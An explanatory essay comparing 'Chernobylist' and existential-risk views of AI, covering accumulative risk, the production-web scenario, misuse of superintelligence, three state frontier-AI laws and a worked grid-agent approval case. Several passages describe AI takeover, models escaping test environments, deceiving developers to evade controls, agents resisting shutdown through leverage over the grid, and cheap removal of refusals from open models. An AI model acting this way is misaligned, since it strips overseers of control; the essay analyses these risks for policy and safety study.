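In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

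Her example takes place in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and made household devices easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

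Whether this could happen depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society has 100 points of capacity to absorb shocks, AI uses up 10 points a year, and people rebuild 8. The capacity runs out after 50 years, although no single year looks much worse than the one before. If people rebuild 10 points a year, it never runs out. In her paper, Kasirzadeh proposes simulations to study such processes but doesn't estimate either rate.

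She agrees with the Chernobylists that ordinary deployed systems can do great damage through tightly coupled networks, but she doesn't assume that people will recover from each accident in time for the next. She agrees with the X-risk camp that a catastrophe could be permanent, but in her account it doesn't come from a single goal-directed agent, as it usually does in theirs. Her argument is weakest on permanence. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed, but the world also recovered from COVID-19.

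Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Stuart Russell classify large-scale harms by who is responsible for them in *TASRA* (2023), short for "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI". They use a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology, which leads to six types of risk:

1. No single group is responsible.
2. The creators didn't expect a large effect on society.
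3. They expected a large effect but not a harmful one.
4. They expected harm and accepted it as a side effect.
5. Criminals or other private groups intended the harm.
6. A state intended it.

The first type includes the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares in minutes. People reversed that damage, but Critch and Russell also imagine an irreversible version. Companies have to automate their management to stay in business, and the automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they respond faster. Eventually mines, factories and freight companies supply one another with no people involved. They pursue targets copied from human business leaders, using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on them too much to shut them down.

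In this "production web", people permanently lose control to systems with the wrong targets, as the X-risk camp fears, but no single AI plans it. As in the Chernobylist view, the parts can each do their job and still cause a disaster together. But there is no operator who could stop the process from a control room, and no company whose mistake caused the disaster.

Critch and Russell's scheme classifies a disaster by what people expected rather than by what the AI did, so it can't settle the dispute between the camps. A blackout and a takeover would both belong to the third type if the developers had expected only benefits. Critch and Russell use the phrase "Chernobyl-like disasters" under the second type, for powerful systems or data that escape from their creators. Such an escape is more like a laboratory leak than the failure of a badly designed reactor.

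Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, thinks the argument over rogue AI misses the main danger. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, and when police raided it, they found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's account.

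Developers can train an AI to refuse such a request, but Nielsen doesn't expect the refusals to last. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that modifying an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. The deeper question is whether any cheap, simple technology could end humanity, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet, but if one exists, a superintelligence could help people find it much sooner.

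Nielsen shares the X-risk camp's fear of superintelligence but not its assumption that the AI must have the wrong goals. Like a Chernobylist, he can worry about AI that stays under human control. But unlike Chernobylists, he doesn't assume that nobody wants the disaster, and he doubts that people can keep fixing problems as they arise.

Nielsen also concludes that much alignment research makes things worse. RLHF made chatbots polite enough to become popular products, and the success of ChatGPT helped start the race to superintelligence. He could be right, but that depends on how much the research lowers some risks and raises others. Suppose it cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 to 5 percent but, by speeding up AI, raises the chance of a deliberate catastrophe from 5 to 8 percent. The two risks then add up to 13 percent instead of 15, so the research is still worth doing. If the second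 risk rises to 12 percent, the total is 17 percent and the research does more harm than good. Nielsen doesn't estimate either effect, and writes that he hopes he is wrong.

### Research that serves both camps

Kasirzadeh has also surveyed what safety researchers work on. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), she and Balint Gyevnar searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

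The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that cause classification errors. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a model, and the third with badly specified systems. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", covered agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included a few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering and that existential risk shouldn't define it, though they think the risk deserves study.

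The review is a more reliable guide to the variety of research than to the proportions. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the X-risk camp publishes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose results applied only to one very specific use of AI. That might have ruled out a study of how to keep one kind of grid controller safe, so the review probably undercounts work that Chernobylists would value too.

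Even so, many of the topics would interest both camps. Some papers study how systems behave when conditions change after training, as they did for the hypothetical grid controller. The same research could help with an agent that learned the wrong goal and reveals it only in a new environment. Someone who can trace a model's internal workings might also find a hidden fault or plan.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety includes any work to reduce harm from AI, and they reject two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, which leaves out much of what Chernobylists care about. The other limits it to the methods of safety engineering, which leaves out instrumental convergence theory and estimates such as Carlsmith's.

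They also point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, so it makes little sense for separate fields to study the two. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

A shared field would probably help researchers notice each other's results, but it wouldn't settle what to fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risks will have no special advantage in reducing harm. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would expect it to have one.

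### Three state laws

In December 2026, the main American laws on the most advanced models come from California, New York and Illinois. Only California's is in force.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
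| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

California's law on "frontier" models, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The second requirement mostly addresses the X-risk camp's concerns, because a model could escape or deceive its developers before any customer uses it.

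The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps to prevent other people from misusing their models.

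Incident reporting is an old method from industrial safety, and Chernobylists would welcome it. But California's definition of catastrophic risk covers few of the accidents they fear. It includes only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

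If a frontier model misread its sensors, without any deception, and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, none of the three descriptions would fit. The company might have to report the deaths as a "loss of control", a separate kind of incident that the law doesn't define. If the grid controller were a small specialised model, the law wouldn't apply.

The definition works better for the kind of warning shots the X-risk camp expects. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. However, these reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals and summaries, starting in January 2027. Engineers at other companies may therefore learn little from an incident, much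 as Chernobyl's operators knew little about the accident at Leningrad.

New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so the law's requirements could grow. Faster reporting is useful to both camps because it can help authorities contain a fault or catch an agent that is still copying itself.

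The biggest difference between the three laws is that Illinois requires audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as yearly compliance checks by an independent third party, and reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. Another California State Assembly analysis shows that an early draft of California's law also required yearly audits, starting in 2030.

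Outside audits address the problem of companies checking their own safety, as when Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX. In *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, a supporter of the law complains that AI companies "grade their own homework". An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but a company with weak rules can pass a compliance audit by following them.

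The laws could affect people far outside the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals. The July text of one, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk much as California's law does, so it would have left a similar gap for ordinary accidents.

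### Three conflicts over policy

Chernobylists generally want people to introduce AI in small steps, find the faults while the stakes are low and expand only after fixing them. The X-risk camp wants developers to stop before a system is capable enough to take over, because nobody could apply the lesson after a takeover. Nielsen accepts that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to work for AI in the short term, but he worries about a sudden jump in power that surprises even experts. Admiral William Leahy, for example, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

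The two policies differ most if lessons from small accidents don't apply to large ones. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster from which nobody recovers. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percent

If lessons from ordinary accidents halve the risk with each generation, the total risk falls to about 2 percent, but it stays at 9.6 percent if they only make AI more reliable at everyday work. For example, separating a customer's live database from the test version limits both faulty and disobedient agents, while a better sensor helps only with faulty ones.

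A government could allow gradual deployment below some level of capability and forbid development above it, but someone would have to choose the level. California requires large developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or require anyone to stop at them. Stokes complained that nobody could say what "more powerful" meant in the pause letter, and that complaint still applies.

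The camps also disagree about whether to regulate the uses of AI or its development. A rule for hospital software can cover models of any size, and its inspectors can be experts on hospitals. A rule for development applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Critch and Russell suggest that companies report their use of computing power, as they already do with money and controlled substances. They cite Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who proposed in 2023 that companies report large training runs and clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips.

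Each camp's rules would miss the other's best example. A limit on computing power would not have covered Epic's sepsis tool, which was not a giant general-purpose model, and a rule about how customers use AI would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke out of test environments. Governments can have both kinds of rule, which leaves the camps in conflict mostly over inspectors, money and liability. Chernobylists have good reason to hold a hospital or power company responsible for what it connects to a model. The X-risk camp has equally good reason to hold the developer responsible, since a hospital can't find a hidden goal in a model that even its developer doesn't understand.

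The third conflict, over who should have access to powerful AI, is the hardest to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience favours many different models over a few. Suppose a country relies on one model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious malfunction. There is then a 1 percent chance that everything fails together. If the country divides the work equally among 20 independent models with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one fails is much higher:

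1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

But each failure disrupts only a twentieth of the work, and other models can take over. A Chernobylist would gladly accept more small failures to avoid one that disrupts all of the work.

Now suppose the 1 percent is the yearly chance that someone uses a given model to release a deadly virus, or that the model escapes and nobody can stop it. One such event is enough to cause a catastrophe, and having 20 models raises the yearly risk of at least one from 1 to 18 percent. The same calculation now supports restricting access instead of spreading it. Models that anyone can download make the problem worse because nobody can recall the copies.

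Nielsen proposes spreading protection rather than dangerous capabilities. He asks whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defence and governance elsewhere. Laboratories that screen orders for dangerous viral sequences, for example, protect people without giving anyone a more capable model. This is a good compromise on weapons, but it does less to reduce the danger of an entire economy relying on a few models. Nielsen also admits that he doesn't see how the whole strategy would work.

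### Approving an AI agent for a power grid

Suppose a power company wants to replace its grid controller with an agent built on a frontier model. The agent would forecast demand, buy electricity, schedule repairs and switch lines on and off. The three state laws described above would not make the company prove that the change is safe, because their duties fall on the model's developer. What would each camp want before anyone approved it?

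A Chernobylist would probably start with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews ways to build safety cases for AI and develops reusable templates. The Chernobylist's evidence would have to come from this grid, with its own weather, equipment and staff. Boeing's assurance that its software already worked on a military tanker shows why a good record elsewhere isn't enough.

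The company could begin by letting the agent only give advice, then let it run one district that engineers can disconnect from the rest. But a trial alone can't prove that rare failures are rare enough. Suppose the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the agent causes a serious failure on fewer than one day in 10,000. If days are independent, the number of days without a failure that the company needs is

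ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 82 years. Running the trial in ten districts would cut this to about eight years, but the districts share the same model and often the same weather, so they aren't really independent. Each major update to the model would also weaken the earlier evidence. A Chernobylist would therefore want simulations of extreme conditions and, above all, limits on the damage when the agent does fail.

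The X-risk camp would begin by testing the model itself, before the company connected it to anything. Its evaluators would look for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and they would try to get around the monitoring, as METR did at OpenAI. They would also deny the agent access to the systems that monitor it and to its own parameters, which it could use to copy itself. A misaligned agent is especially worrying on the grid because whoever controls the electricity can put pressure on everyone who needs it, including the people who might want to switch the agent off. Above some level of capability, someone in this camp would refuse approval regardless of the test results. MIRI wouldn't want anyone to build such a model.

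Both camps would want many of the same precautions, such as giving the agent only the access its work requires, keeping records it can't alter, and retaining enough trained staff to run the grid by hand.

The two camps might clash over backups. A Chernobylist cares greatly about continuous power, because suddenly losing the controller could itself cause a blackout. An obvious solution is to keep several copies of the agent at different sites, ready to take over if one stops. The X-risk camp would consider this a serious mistake, because the company would have built an agent that keeps running when someone tries to turn it off.

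Extra copies of the agent are also a poor safeguard by Chernobylist standards, because they share the same faults. A better backup would be a simple conventional controller that can keep the grid stable until the staff take over. It wouldn't share the agent's faults, and the staff could switch off every copy of the agent without blacking out the city.
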